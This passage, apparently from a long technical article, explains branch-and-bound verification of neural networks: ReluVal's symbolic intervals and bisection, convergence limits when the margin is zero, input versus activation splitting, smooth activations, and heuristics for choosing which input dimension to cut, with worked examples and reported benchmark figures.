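By Wang and colleagues' measurements, symbolic intervals remove 85.67% of the error in the output limits that plain interval arithmetic produces. They also tested the effect on the whole search, using plain interval arithmetic with bisection as the baseline:

| Addition | Cut in deepest level | Cut in average depth | Cut in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
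| Monotonicity test | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

The depth figures for symbolic intervals are the best case ("up to"). Even so, a 99.99% cut in running time makes the program about 10,000 times faster, although each forward pass takes more computation.

Depth and time change by such different amounts because the number of boxes can double with every level of the tree. A tree that is full to level 10 ends in about a thousand boxes, and one that is full to level 20 ends in about a million. This is also why the monotonicity test can matter while hardly changing the depth. In a full tree 50 levels deep, reducing the depth by half a percent, or a quarter of a level, removes about 16% of the boxes. Real bisection trees are far from full, so this is only a rough guide, but Wang and colleagues find that the test helps most when the average depth is high.

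### What the convergence proof guarantees

Wang and colleagues claim that refinement always converges in a finite number of steps. They rely on Moore's theorem that cutting every side of a box X into N equal parts leaves an excess width of at most 2L·w(X)/N. The interval for each piece is at most L·w(X)/N wide and contains at least one output that the network actually produces there, so it extends past the true range by at most L·w(X)/N at either end. The argument is for plain intervals but also covers symbolic ones, which are never wider.

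This reasoning needs the pieces to cover the box, and the formula in the paper doesn't quite do that. It defines the refined output as

F(X₁,₁, …, X_d,₁) ∪ F(X₁,₂, …, X_d,₂) ∪ … ∪ F(X₁,N, …, X_d,N),

where X_i,j is the j-th part of side i. One index runs over all the sides together, so the union contains only the N boxes along the diagonal. Take the function x₁ − x₂ with both inputs between −2 and 2, and let N be 2. The diagonal boxes are the quarter where both inputs are negative and the quarter where both are positive. The function lies between −2 and 2 on each of them, so the union is [−2, 2]. The true range is [−4, 4], and the point (2, −2), where the function equals 4, is in a quarter that the formula leaves out.

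The fix is to combine every part of each side with every part of the other sides, which takes N^d boxes instead of N. With five inputs and N = 10, that is 100,000 boxes instead of 10. The program doesn't have this problem, because each cut keeps both halves, so the tree always covers the whole box.

With a single input, the two readings agree. Brucker and Stell (2025), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, prove that case in Isabelle, software that checks every step of a proof. They divide the interval of a function of one real variable into N equal parts and arrive at the same limit. Their result confirms the core of the argument but doesn't extend to networks with several inputs.

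The theorem gives little indication of how long a proof will take. To make the error in the margin's lower bound smaller than the true minimum μ, a uniform grid needs more than L·w(X)/μ parts per side. If that ratio is 100, five inputs need over 10 billion boxes. ReluVal may need far fewer because it stops splitting a box once the bound there passes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), a paper on ReluVal's successor, notes that bisection becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows.

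Wang and colleagues expect refinement to converge faster on networks with a low Lipschitz constant. That is plausible, but the L in the theorem can be far larger than the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, the network that adds 2x and −x has an output slope of 1, but plain interval arithmetic gives an output interval three times as wide as the input range.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the search reaches an answer. The theorem guarantees only that finitely many cuts bring the error below any positive tolerance, which is enough if the smallest margin is positive. If the smallest margin is negative, the margin is also negative in a small region around the point where it is smallest. The midpoint of some box will fall in that region once the nearby boxes are small enough, provided the search keeps cutting them along every side.

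If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the theorem gives no guarantee. Let h = ReLU(x) and take the margin h − x/2, which equals |x|/2 and is zero only at x = 0. Suppose the property allows a margin of zero, so that it is true. If x runs from −1 to 1, the first cut falls at zero, the neuron is stable in both halves, and in exact arithmetic the bound is exactly 0 in each, which completes the proof. If x runs from −1 to 2, the cuts fall at 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, but never at zero, so one box always has zero in its interior. If that box ends at u, ReluVal's lower bound on its margin is −u/2, which approaches zero but never reaches it. No midpoint violates the property either, so without a limit on iterations the program would run forever. Even when a cut falls at zero, outward rounding can prevent the proof by pushing a bound of exactly zero slightly below it.

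A point where the margin touches zero can also prevent the search from finding a real counterexample elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' version of ReluVal searches depth-first by default, following one branch of the tree to the end before trying another. If that branch leads to such a point, the search stays there until it reaches its limit and returns "unknown", even if another branch contains a clear violation.

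### Mapping the safe part of a box

A counterexample shows that a property fails somewhere in the box, but not how much of the box violates it. ReluVal has an optional mode that keeps splitting after the first violation until the pieces reach a chosen minimum width. It sorts the pieces into those it has proved safe and those that contain at least one violating input.

Wang and colleagues tried this on three properties, with a minimum width of 0.000001. One property requires an ACAS Xu network to advise a strong right turn at any distance between 400 and 10,000 feet, with the two angles and two speeds fixed. ReluVal divided this range into 262,144 (2^18) pieces, each about a centimeter wide if they are equal. It proved 163,915 pieces safe, found violations in 98,229, and timed out on one, though these counts add up to one more than the stated total. The network gives the right advice up to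 6,402.36 feet, and violations occur from there to 10,000 feet.

On another property, the violations fell into two separate ranges, from −0.2 to −0.186 and from −0.103 to 0, with a safe gap between them. A single counterexample would not have revealed that gap. The map had 14,645 safe pieces, 18,121 with violations and 2 that timed out. The remaining property had one range of violations, from −0.1 to 0.0085, and one piece that timed out.

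The timeouts probably come from the zero-margin problem again. The margin crosses zero at the edge of a violating range, so the piece containing that edge can't pass, however small it is. If the piece's midpoint is safe, the program can't classify it as a violation either. There is one timeout for each edge inside the range, which fits this explanation.

A designer could use such a map to keep a system away from inputs where its network fails. In the turn-advice example, though, only the distance varied. Mapping all five ACAS Xu inputs as finely, with 18 halvings each, could take up to 2^90 pieces, or about 10^27.

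## What an input cut and an activation cut each do to the bounds

ReluVal cuts only the input, so every piece it bounds is a box. A verifier that cuts on a neuron gets pieces with slanted sides. How much that cut tightens the bounds depends on whether the bounding method can work with those shapes.

### Tightening every layer a little, or one neuron completely

After an input cut, the verifier changes one input limit and repeats its forward pass, without having to decide which neuron matters. In the two-input network, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), y = −a − b, and both inputs run from −2 to 2. The first cut, at x₁ = 0, lowers the upper limit on b from 4 to 2 on the half where x₁ ≥ 0, and does the same for a on the other half. Three such cuts raise the lower bound on y from −8 to −4, which proves that y > −5.

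According to Bunel and colleagues, input cuts have the advantage that tighter input limits let the verifier recompute the limits at every layer, whereas an activation cut may not tighten the layers before the neuron it cuts. Suppose x runs from −1 to 1, and let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(p − 0.5). If q is active, p and x must both be at least 0.5, so p is active too. A forward pass misses this, because it computes the range of p from x and never works backward from q. A linear program can show that p is stable, because the triangle relaxation requires p ≤ (x + 1)/2, which together with p ≥ 0.5 gives x ≥ 0. But the verifier has to solve a separate linear program for each limit it refreshes. Bunel and colleagues found that refreshing only some of the layers is sometimes enough.

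An input cut tightens each neuron's bounds only a little. If a neuron adds up five inputs with equal weights and equal ranges, halving one of those ranges narrows the neuron's range by a tenth. An activation cut removes all the looseness at the chosen neuron, because the neuron is linear on each side of the cut. It also restricts several inputs together, and *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives this as a reason that activation cuts suit problems with many inputs.

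### Carrying the condition

In the two-input network, an activation cut on a gives an easy case where a is inactive and y is at least −4. The case where a is active fails if the verifier doesn't use the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, because the bound stays at −8. Shrinking the input limits doesn't help, because this case covers a triangle with corners at (−2, 2), (2, −2) and (2, 2), and the smallest box around it is the original box. Cutting on b as well leaves a case where both neurons are active. That can happen only on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, where y is zero, but interval arithmetic still gives a bound of −8.

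One activation cut is enough with a linear program, which can take x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 as an extra constraint. Under that constraint, the largest value of −x₁ − x₂ is 0, so b is inactive, y equals −(x₁ + x₂), and the minimum of y is −4.

Linear programs are slow, however, and hard to run on graphics processors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to carry the condition through ordinary bound propagation with a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets how much weight a constraint gets. In the example, write z for x₁ + x₂. The verifier needs an upper limit on −z where z ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the product βz can't be negative there, so

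−z ≤ −z + βz = (β − 1)z.

The verifier can now ignore the condition and maximize the right-hand side over the whole box, where z runs from −4 to 4. The maximum is 4|β − 1|, which is 4 at β = 0 (the bound without the cut), 2 at β = 0.5, and 0 at β = 1. The bound of 0 shows that b is inactive.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve β with a few gradient steps and stop at any time without risking a false proof. In a larger network, each cut neuron gets its own multiplier. If the bounds on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best multipliers and slopes for the relaxed neurons give the same bound as the linear program.

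### Cases that cannot occur

Every box that an input cut produces contains inputs. An activation cut can produce a case that contains none, because two conditions may contradict each other. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, showed that this can prevent a proof altogether. Their example has two identical neurons and the output

f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

with x between −1 and 1. The property is f ≥ 0, which is true because f is always zero. Cutting on both neurons gives four cases:

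| First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Bound without the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x − x | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | 0 − x | −1 |
| Active | Inactive | x − 0 | −1 |

The last two cases need x to be both negative and nonnegative. Bound propagation that drops the conditions doesn't detect this contradiction and returns −1, and no neuron is left to cut. Xu and colleagues conclude that activation splitting with this kind of bound propagation alone is incomplete, even after the splits have fixed every neuron. They also prove that it becomes complete if a linear program checks the fully cut cases and removes the impossible ones. Their verifier calls the linear program only when further cuts stop helping or none remain.

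A single input cut at zero also proves the property, because both neurons are stable in each half and the difference is exactly zero. The cut has to be exactly at the kink, since the smallest margin here is zero.

Multipliers can detect contradictions too. Change the second neuron to ReLU(x − 0.5), and take the case where the first neuron is inactive and the second is active. It requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. The output would be 0.5 − x, and its bound over the box is −0.5. With a multiplier for each condition, the verifier can instead minimize

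0.5 − x + β₁x − β₂(x − 0.5).

Setting β₁ = 1 + β₂ cancels x and leaves 0.5 + 0.5β₂. This expression grows without limit as β₂ grows, so the impossible case counts as verified. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use this effect to prove that their method is complete for ReLU networks without a linear programming solver.

Contradictory cases are especially common when a network has few inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches along a straight line, and 50 lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions. Fifty neurons have 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations of states, so nearly all of them are impossible.

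### Fewer pieces or cheaper pieces

Bounds that include conditions take longer to compute, so the cut that needs fewer pieces isn't always faster. Lemesle and colleagues compared the two cuts within one verifier, PyRAT, on a network that detects failed mooring lines on offshore platforms. The network has 7 inputs and 75 hidden neurons, and they checked four properties over wide input ranges. Their faster bounds use zonotopes, sets that describe each neuron as a weighted sum of shared unknowns. Constrained zonotopes add linear conditions on those unknowns, so they can represent an activation cut.

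| Cut and bounds | Bound computations, four properties | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Input cuts, zonotopes | 14,124 | 94.88 s |
| Input cuts, constrained zonotopes | 4,576 | 140.49 s |
| Activation cuts, constrained zonotopes | 2,300 | 95.25 s |

Activation cuts needed about a sixth as many bound computations as input cuts that used faster bounds, but the total time was almost the same. When both used constrained zonotopes, activation cuts needed fewer computations on three properties and more on the fourth (657, against 557 for input cuts). Four properties of one small network are too few to settle which cut is better, but they show that the number of pieces alone doesn't reliably predict speed.

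The same trade-off appears among verifiers that use only activation cuts. *Beta-CROWN* reports results for 100 properties of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The three methods below choose neurons by the same basic rule and differ mainly in how they compute bounds. Each method had one hour per property.

| Bounds | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
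| Linear programs | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Bound propagation without the conditions, with occasional linear programs | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| Bound propagation with multipliers | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |

The fastest method examined about 500 times as many branches as the slowest. Some of the speedup may come from hardware, because the first two rows repeat figures that each method's developers reported. Still, using multipliers keeps most of the speed of bound propagation while retaining the constraints from the cuts.

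### A property that bisection never proves

In the two-input network, input cuts succeed with the simplest bounds and activation cuts need better ones. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give an example that favors activation cuts. They use it to argue for slanted cuts of the input space. Their network computes the larger of two inputs as

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x),

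with both inputs between 0 and 1. The property is that the output is at most 1. It is true with nothing to spare, since the output equals 1 along the whole top and right edges of the square.

The first neuron is always active and contributes x. The second has an input between −1 and 1, so its upper line is (y − x + 1)/2. The sum of the two, (x + y + 1)/2, is an upper bound on the output and reaches 1.5 at the corner (1, 1).

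Cutting both inputs at 0.5 gives four quarters. In the upper-left quarter, y is at least x, so the second neuron is active and the output is y, which is at most 1. In the lower-right quarter, the second neuron is inactive and the output is x, which is also at most 1. The lower-left quarter has a bound of 0.75. Only the upper-right quarter fails, with a bound of 1.25.

That quarter presents the same problem at half the size. On a square of side h in the corner, y − x runs from −h to h, the second neuron's upper line is (y − x + h)/2, and the bound on the output is

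(x + y + h)/2 ≤ 1 + h/2.

Each round of cuts halves the excess and never removes it, so without a time limit the search would run forever.

Moving the cuts away from the midpoint doesn't complete the proof. If the corner box has width p and height q, the bound is 1 + pq/(p + q), which is above 1 for every box with an interior. In the earlier one-input example with the margin |x|/2, a cut at the kink would have completed the proof. Here the kink runs along the diagonal y = x and meets the corner, so any cut of the corner box parallel to a side leaves a piece where the second neuron is unstable.

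One activation cut on the second neuron completes the proof. The output is x + (y − x) = y if the neuron is active and x if it is inactive. Both are at most 1 over the whole square, so the verifier can ignore the constraint that the neuron is active or inactive. It must still keep linear expressions, because plain intervals would bound x and y − x separately by 1 in the active case and give an upper bound of 2.

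Now suppose the property allows some slack, so that the output may be as large as 1 + d. The corner square passes once 1 + h/2 is below 1 + d, so h must be below 2d. With d = 0.01, a side of 1/64 is short enough. If the verifier cuts x first and then y in any half that still fails, it needs 17 bisections. Halving d adds about three more, because only the boxes around one corner need further cuts. The activation cut needs two cases for any d.

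### When each search has to end

For a ReLU network with N unstable neurons, activation cuts produce at most 2^N final cases. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) that the analysis is exact once the verifier has cut every neuron. If the bounds take the conditions from each cut into account, the search therefore ends even when the smallest margin is zero, at least in exact arithmetic.

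The limit of 2^N doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the margin, but it is rarely a useful estimate of the running time. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, it is about 10^90. Most searches stop long before they reach it, because the verifier can prove whole groups of cases at once. Ugare and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and four ReLUs, where a complete tree would have 31 nodes. The first bound is −7, and the proof requires at least 0. Their verifier completes the proof after four cuts and nine bound computations.

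An input box can be cut any number of times, and bisection is sure to finish only if the smallest margin is positive. The number of boxes depends on that margin and on the number of inputs. The number of neurons matters only indirectly, by affecting how tight the bounds are and how long each one takes to compute. A network with thousands of neurons and three inputs may therefore need few boxes if its margin is large, but if the margin is zero, bisection may never finish even with a single unstable neuron.

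### Sigmoid, tanh and other smooth functions

Many networks use activation functions that curve everywhere instead of bending at one point, such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, which has the same shape but rises from −1 to 1. These functions have no linear active and inactive states, so cutting every neuron once no longer gives an exact problem.

Suppose a sigmoid neuron has an input between −2 and 2, and the verifier cuts it at zero. From 0 to 2, the tightest straight line that lies below the curve and meets it at both ends still leaves a gap of up to 0.041. Another cut at 1 reduces the largest gap to 0.007 between 0 and 1, and to 0.012 between 1 and 2. Further cuts keep shrinking the gaps, but no finite number of cuts closes them. Lemesle and colleagues note that their relaxation of the sigmoid adds an error term whatever the neuron's range, and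 they state that PyRAT is complete only for ReLU networks.

Cutting on smooth neurons can still be very effective. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, developed a verifier called GenBaB that cuts a neuron's range at a chosen point and relaxes the function again on each side. The midpoint can be a poor choice, particularly for a function such as sine. GenBaB instead looks for the point p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides:

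∫ from l to p of (upper₁ − lower₁) dz + ∫ from p to u of (upper₂ − lower₂) dz.

Here l and u are the limits on the neuron's input, and each side of the cut has its own pair of lines. GenBaB works out good cutting points in advance for many pairs of limits and stores them in a table for quick lookup during a proof. On a 4×100 network with sine activations, it raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. It also handles multiplication, which transformers use, by choosing which of the two inputs to cut.

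These cuts tighten the bounds but don't restore the 2^N limit, because the same neuron may need any number of cuts, depending on the margin.

Input splitting needs no change for smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh. Both functions are increasing, so interval arithmetic can apply them to the two ends of a range, as it does with ReLU. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4 and that of tanh is at most 1, so the sigmoid shrinks a range to at most a quarter of its width and tanh never widens it. The width of the output interval is then at most a constant times the width of the box, which is all that Moore's theorem requires. If the smallest margin is positive, repeated bisection proves the property for sigmoid, tanh and any mixture of them with ReLU. The centred form also converges faster on smooth networks, because it keeps the second-order convergence that it loses at the kink of a ReLU.

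The zero-margin case remains, and it is hard for smooth networks. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that deciding properties of networks with sigmoid, tanh and a few related functions is equivalent to a question the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. He asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. The question was still open when the paper was written, and Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer for every such network.

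The search is guaranteed to end if the verifier may accept margins down to −δ, for some δ > 0. The verifier keeps cutting until the interval for the margin on every remaining box is narrower than δ. If the lower end of a box's interval is at least −δ, the box is acceptable. If it is below −δ, the upper end must be below zero, so every input in the box is a counterexample. *Verisig* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for sigmoid networks. It translates the network into a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete jumps, and shows that the problem becomes decidable once every constraint is relaxed by a small δ.

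A guaranteed answer can still take far too long to compute. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that finding a network's maximum or minimum output is NP-complete for both ReLU and smooth activations, even when some error is allowed.

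## Choosing which input dimension to cut

When a bound is too loose to prove the property, a verifier that splits the input must choose a dimension to halve. In ReluVal's toy network, plain interval arithmetic completes the proof after one cut on y, but a cut on x leaves the upper bound slightly too high. The verifier can then finish by cutting y in the half that failed, which brings the total to five bound computations instead of three. Bad choices add more work in a deep search, because a cut that doesn't tighten the bounds replaces one hard box with two.

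The choice of dimension determines how many boxes the proof needs and, in a few cases, whether the search ends. It cannot produce a false proof, because the two halves always cover the box.

### The longest edge

The simplest rule cuts the dimension i with the largest width, wᵢ = uᵢ − lᵢ, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits on that input. This takes almost no computation. Bunel and colleagues used the rule in BaB, their basic input-splitting verifier. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the two most common options in alpha-beta-CROWN. That verifier runs bound propagation on graphics processors and won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Lemesle and colleagues.

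The rule has one real virtue. It keeps shrinking every side of the box, which is what the convergence guarantee for bisection requires.

The widest-input rule uses no information about the network. If an input has no effect on the margin, the rule still cuts it as often as any other input of the same width, and each of those cuts doubles the number of boxes with no benefit. The rule also depends on units. If an ACAS Xu distance runs from 400 to 10,000 feet and an angle covers a full circle, about 6.28 radians, the first 11 cuts on every branch would go to the distance. Rescaling the inputs avoids this, but then the choice of scale decides the order of the cuts.

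### The smear value

ReluVal's rule, which Wang and colleagues call influence analysis, also takes the network's slope into account. If Gᵢ is an interval that contains every slope of the output along dimension i, the smear value is

sᵢ = (largest absolute value in Gᵢ) · wᵢ.

The smear value of input i is an upper limit on how much the output can change when only that input moves across the box. The verifier cuts the dimension with the largest smear value. In the toy network, x has slope 1 and width 2, and y has slope 2 and width 4, so their smear values are 2 and 8, and the rule correctly cuts y. The longest-edge rule also cuts y, because y has the wider range.

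Wang and colleagues took the smear value from earlier interval methods, including INTBIS, a 1990 software package by Kearfott and Novoa. Csendes and Ratz compared four rules for global optimization, one of which is the same rule in another form. That rule ranks dimensions by the width of the term Gᵢ·(Xᵢ − cᵢ) in the centred form, where Xᵢ is the input's range and cᵢ its midpoint. Because Xᵢ − cᵢ runs from −wᵢ/2 to wᵢ/2, this width equals sᵢ.

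ReluVal's backward pass already supplies the slope intervals for its monotonicity test, so the scores add only one multiplication per input.

Wang and colleagues compared the smear rule with cutting the inputs one after another in a fixed order. The rule reduced the search's maximum depth by 10.65%, its average depth by 10.85% and the running time by up to 96.04%, about a 25-fold speedup. But a fixed order is a weak baseline, since it makes a fifth of the cuts on each of the five ACAS Xu inputs even if one of them hardly matters. And because it uses neither slopes nor widths, the experiment doesn't show how much the slopes add to the widths.

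ReluVal's formula scores each input by multiplying its width by the largest absolute value in its slope interval, but the pseudocode multiplies by the upper end of the interval, sign included. For an input of width 1 whose slope lies between −10 and 1, the formula gives 10 and the pseudocode gives 1. A verifier that followed the pseudocode could put off cutting an input that pushes the output steeply down. This can slow verification but can't make a proof wrong. The verifier would still cut that input eventually, because the other inputs' scores fall as their ranges shrink. Only an input whose slope is never positive might never be cut, and the monotonicity test normally deals with those before any cut.

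*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020), a later tool, verifies that two versions of a network, such as an original and a compressed copy, give nearly the same output. It makes the same simplification, defining the smear value with the upper end of the slope interval, although a worked example in the paper applies ReluVal's rule with absolute values.

That example shows why the slope has to be the slope of the margin rather than of the network's raw output. The original network has slope 1.1 along the first input, which has width 1.5, and a slope between −0.5 and 0 along the second, which has width 1. Its smear values are therefore 1.65 and 0.5, so the first input looks like the better one to cut. But the property concerns the difference between the two networks, whose slope is −0.1 along the first input and between −0.5 and 1 along the second. The smear values for that difference are 0.15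 and 1, so the second input is the better one to cut.

### Influence and looseness

Even with the right slopes, the smear value measures how much an input moves the output. A cut helps by removing looseness, which is something else. Paulsen and colleagues give a function that separates the two:

f = ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂),

with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The three terms lie in [5, 15], [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the interval for f is [4, 17]. The true range is [5, 16].

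Cutting x₁ at 2 gives [4, 12] and [9, 17], which together still cover [4, 17]. Cutting x₂ at 0 gives [5, 15] on the lower half, where both of x₂'s neurons are inactive. On the upper half both are active, so their symbolic expressions combine to 2x₂ − x₂ = x₂ and the interval is [5, 16]. Together the two halves give [5, 16], which is the exact output range.

The smear rule chooses x₁, whose slope of 5 and width of 2 give a smear value of 10. The slope along x₂ lies between −1 and 2, which gives a smear value of 4. x₁ has a large influence on f, but it contributes no looseness because the first neuron is active throughout the box.

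Suppose the property is f ≤ 16.5. The smear rule cuts x₁ at 2 and then at 2.5. The smear value of x₁ falls below that of x₂ only in the box where x₁ runs from 2.5 to 3. The proof takes seven bound computations, but would take three if the verifier cut x₂ first. Cutting only x₁ would never complete the proof, because the box that contains x₁ = 3 always has an upper bound of 17.

ReluVal itself would partly avoid this problem. The slope along x₁ is always positive, so the monotonicity test replaces the range of x₁ with its two end values, 1 and 3. Both pieces then have zero width in x₁, so the next cut has to be on x₂, and the proof takes five bound computations.

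Global optimization offers a simple correction. Another rule in Csendes and Ratz's comparison replaces the largest absolute slope with the width of the slope interval:

(upper end of Gᵢ − lower end of Gᵢ) · wᵢ.

For Paulsen and colleagues' function, the score is 0 for x₁ and 3 · 2 = 6 for x₂, so the rule correctly cuts x₂. When the slope for an input is known exactly, the function is linear along that input, and a bound that keeps linear expressions adds no error there. Plain interval arithmetic can still overestimate the output range by a lot. In ReluVal's toy network, both slopes are known exactly, so both scores are zero, yet plain intervals overestimate the output's width by 12, with 4 due to x and 8 due to y. Which rule works better therefore depends on how the verifier computes its bounds.

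### Trying every cut

A more direct way to find a helpful cut is to test them all. Bunel and colleagues do this in BaBSB, a version of their verifier with what they call smart branching. For each dimension i, it splits the box in half and computes a fast lower bound on the margin in both halves, fᵢ₀ and fᵢ₁. It then cuts the dimension with the largest value of

min(fᵢ₀, fᵢ₁).

The rule uses the minimum of the two bounds because a proof needs both halves to pass. Bunel and colleagues mention the maximum and the product as alternatives.

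For Paulsen and colleagues' function, with the margin 16.5 − f and ReluVal's symbolic intervals, the worse half has a lower bound of −0.5 after a cut on x₁ and 0.5 after a cut on x₂. The rule selects x₂ because it measures the improvement in the bound directly.

With d inputs, each choice of dimension takes 2d trial bounds, which is 10 for an ACAS Xu network and 1,568 for a digit classifier with 784 pixels. BaBSB can do this on small networks because a trial bound takes only a fast backward pass, while the bound used to decide whether a box passes requires solving many linear programs.

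Bunel and colleagues compared BaBSB with BaB, which differs only in cutting the longest edge. On 20 ACAS Xu properties, BaBSB examined about a tenth as many boxes as BaB. It also took slightly less time per box, 1.81 seconds against 2.11, so computing the trial bounds did not noticeably slow it down.

Testing every input dimension before each cut would be less worthwhile for a verifier whose real bounds are already fast to compute. If the trial and real bounds come from the same method, the verifier can reuse the two results for the dimension it picks. It then computes 2d bounds per cut instead of 2, where d is the number of input dimensions, so testing every dimension saves time only if it reduces the number of cuts by more than a factor of d. A tenfold reduction would still save time with five inputs but not with twenty.

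Looking only one cut ahead can also mislead. Let z = x₁ + x₂ and take

f = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) + 0.1·(ReLU(x₃) − ReLU(x₃)),

with all three inputs between −1 and 1. The true value is always zero, and ReluVal's symbolic intervals give a lower bound of −2.1. Almost all of the looseness comes from z. But if the verifier cuts x₁ at zero, z can still reach 2 and fall below zero in the upper half, so the worse bound stays at −2.1. The same happens with x₂. Cutting x₃ raises the bound to −2 in both halves, so the look-ahead rule starts with the least important input. Proving f > −1.5 then takes 11 bound computations, even if the verifier resolves the ties that follow in the best way. The smear values are 2 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 0.2 for x₃, and the smear rule needs only five.

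### Shadow prices

In *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) object to the smear value because its bound on the slope may be very loose, and even when the network reaches that slope, it may do so only in a tiny part of the box. They argue that the rule should instead be based on the unstable neurons, which are the source of the looseness.

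The verifier already solves two linear programs for each hidden neuron to find the lower and upper limits on its input. The solution to a linear program includes a dual value for every constraint, which is the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint moves. For example, if a first-layer neuron computes x₁ + x₂, the upper bound on x₁ has a dual value of 1 in the linear program for the neuron's upper limit, so lowering that bound by 0.5 lowers the neuron's upper limit by 0.5.

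The calculation takes more steps in deeper layers because moving a face also changes the limits on earlier neurons, and those limits set the slanted upper lines of their triangles. Rubies-Royo and colleagues therefore work forward through the network, using each layer's rates to compute the next layer's.

Halving the box moves one face to the center. The rates give an estimate of each neuron's new limits, l and u, and the score for dimension i is

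L(i) = −Σ max(0, u)·min(0, l),

summed over all hidden neurons. The verifier cuts the dimension with the lowest score. A stable neuron contributes nothing, and an unstable one contributes −ul, which is twice the area of its relaxation triangle. The rule therefore selects the cut that is expected to leave the smallest total triangle area.

For Paulsen and colleagues' function, the two unstable neurons contribute 4 and 1, for a total of 5. Moving a face in x₁ leaves that total unchanged, while moving either face in x₂ to zero reduces it to 0, so the rule cuts x₂.

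A verifier gets the shadow prices without extra computation only if it already solves the linear programs, and an ACAS Xu network may need up to 600 of these for each box. The estimates are exact in the first layer but only approximate in later layers, because they extrapolate across half the width of the box. The sum also counts every neuron equally, so a wide triangle whose neuron has almost no effect on the margin can outweigh a narrower one that is preventing the proof.

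Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared this rule with the smear rule inside the same verifier, with the same bounds and a limit of three hours per network. They used the ten standard ACAS Xu properties. Neither rule settled property 7 in time. The results for the others were:

| Property | Result | Boxes, smear rule | Boxes, shadow prices | Time relative to smear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
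| 2 | Counterexamples | 799 | 553 | 0.87 |
| 3 | Proved | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
| 4 | Proved | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
| 5 | Proved | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| 6 | Proved with shadow prices only | over 1,808 | 1,210 | under 0.68 |
| 8 | Counterexample | 95 | 245 | 1.22 |
| 9 | Proved | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
| 10 | Proved | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

The figures for property 2 cover the 30 networks that both rules settled. The smear rule timed out on four others and the shadow-price rule on two.

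The proved properties are the best test, because a proof has to cover every part of the box. On the six that both rules proved, using shadow prices cut the running time by 8% to 23% on five and by 64% on property 3. These gains are useful but much smaller than the tenfold drop in the number of boxes when BaBSB replaced the longest-edge rule. The two comparisons use different bounds and baselines, so their gains shouldn't be multiplied together.

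On property 8, which Rubies-Royo and colleagues tested on only one network, the shadow-price rule examined more than twice as many boxes, even though its average search depth was 18.3 instead of 24.1. Luck may explain this poor result, since a search that ends in a counterexample can stop at the first one it finds.

### Reading the score off the linear bound

The main alternative to the longest edge in alpha-beta-CROWN needs no extra calculation. Bound propagation gives a linear lower bound on the margin,

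margin ≥ a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b,

and the verifier cuts the dimension with the largest value of |aᵢ|·wᵢ. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule to the longest edge, but they caution that it doesn't always bring an improvement.

The score is twice the amount by which input i lowers the linear bound from the center of the box to the corner where the bound is lowest. It uses the slope of that bound, whereas the smear value uses the worst slope the network might have.

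The score still measures influence, though. If the coefficients stayed the same after a cut on dimension i, the bound would rise by half the score in one half of the box and would not change in the other, which keeps the lowest corner. Any gain in that second half has to come from tighter relaxations, which the score doesn't measure.

For Paulsen and colleagues' function, if the verifier uses the lower line h ≥ 0 for ReLU(x₂), the upper bound on f is 5x₁ + x₂ + 1. Then x₁ scores 10 and x₂ scores 2, so the rule cuts x₁, as the smear rule does. If the verifier uses h ≥ x₂ instead, the bound becomes 5x₁ + 1, which is at most 16. This proves f ≤ 16.5 without a cut, so improving the relaxation can help more than improving the choice of cut.

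A better relaxation can also spoil the score. Take the margin

0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.01t,

with x and t between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.09, and one cut at x = 0 would prove the property. The upper line for the subtracted ReLU is (x + 1)/2. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for the other ReLU, and the tightest result comes from α = 1/2. The two x terms then cancel, which leaves a bound of −0.4 + 0.01t. The coefficient of x is zero, so its score is zero, even though x causes all of the looseness. The rule cuts t. In each half the score of t is smaller but still positive, so the rule cuts t again, and the search never ends.

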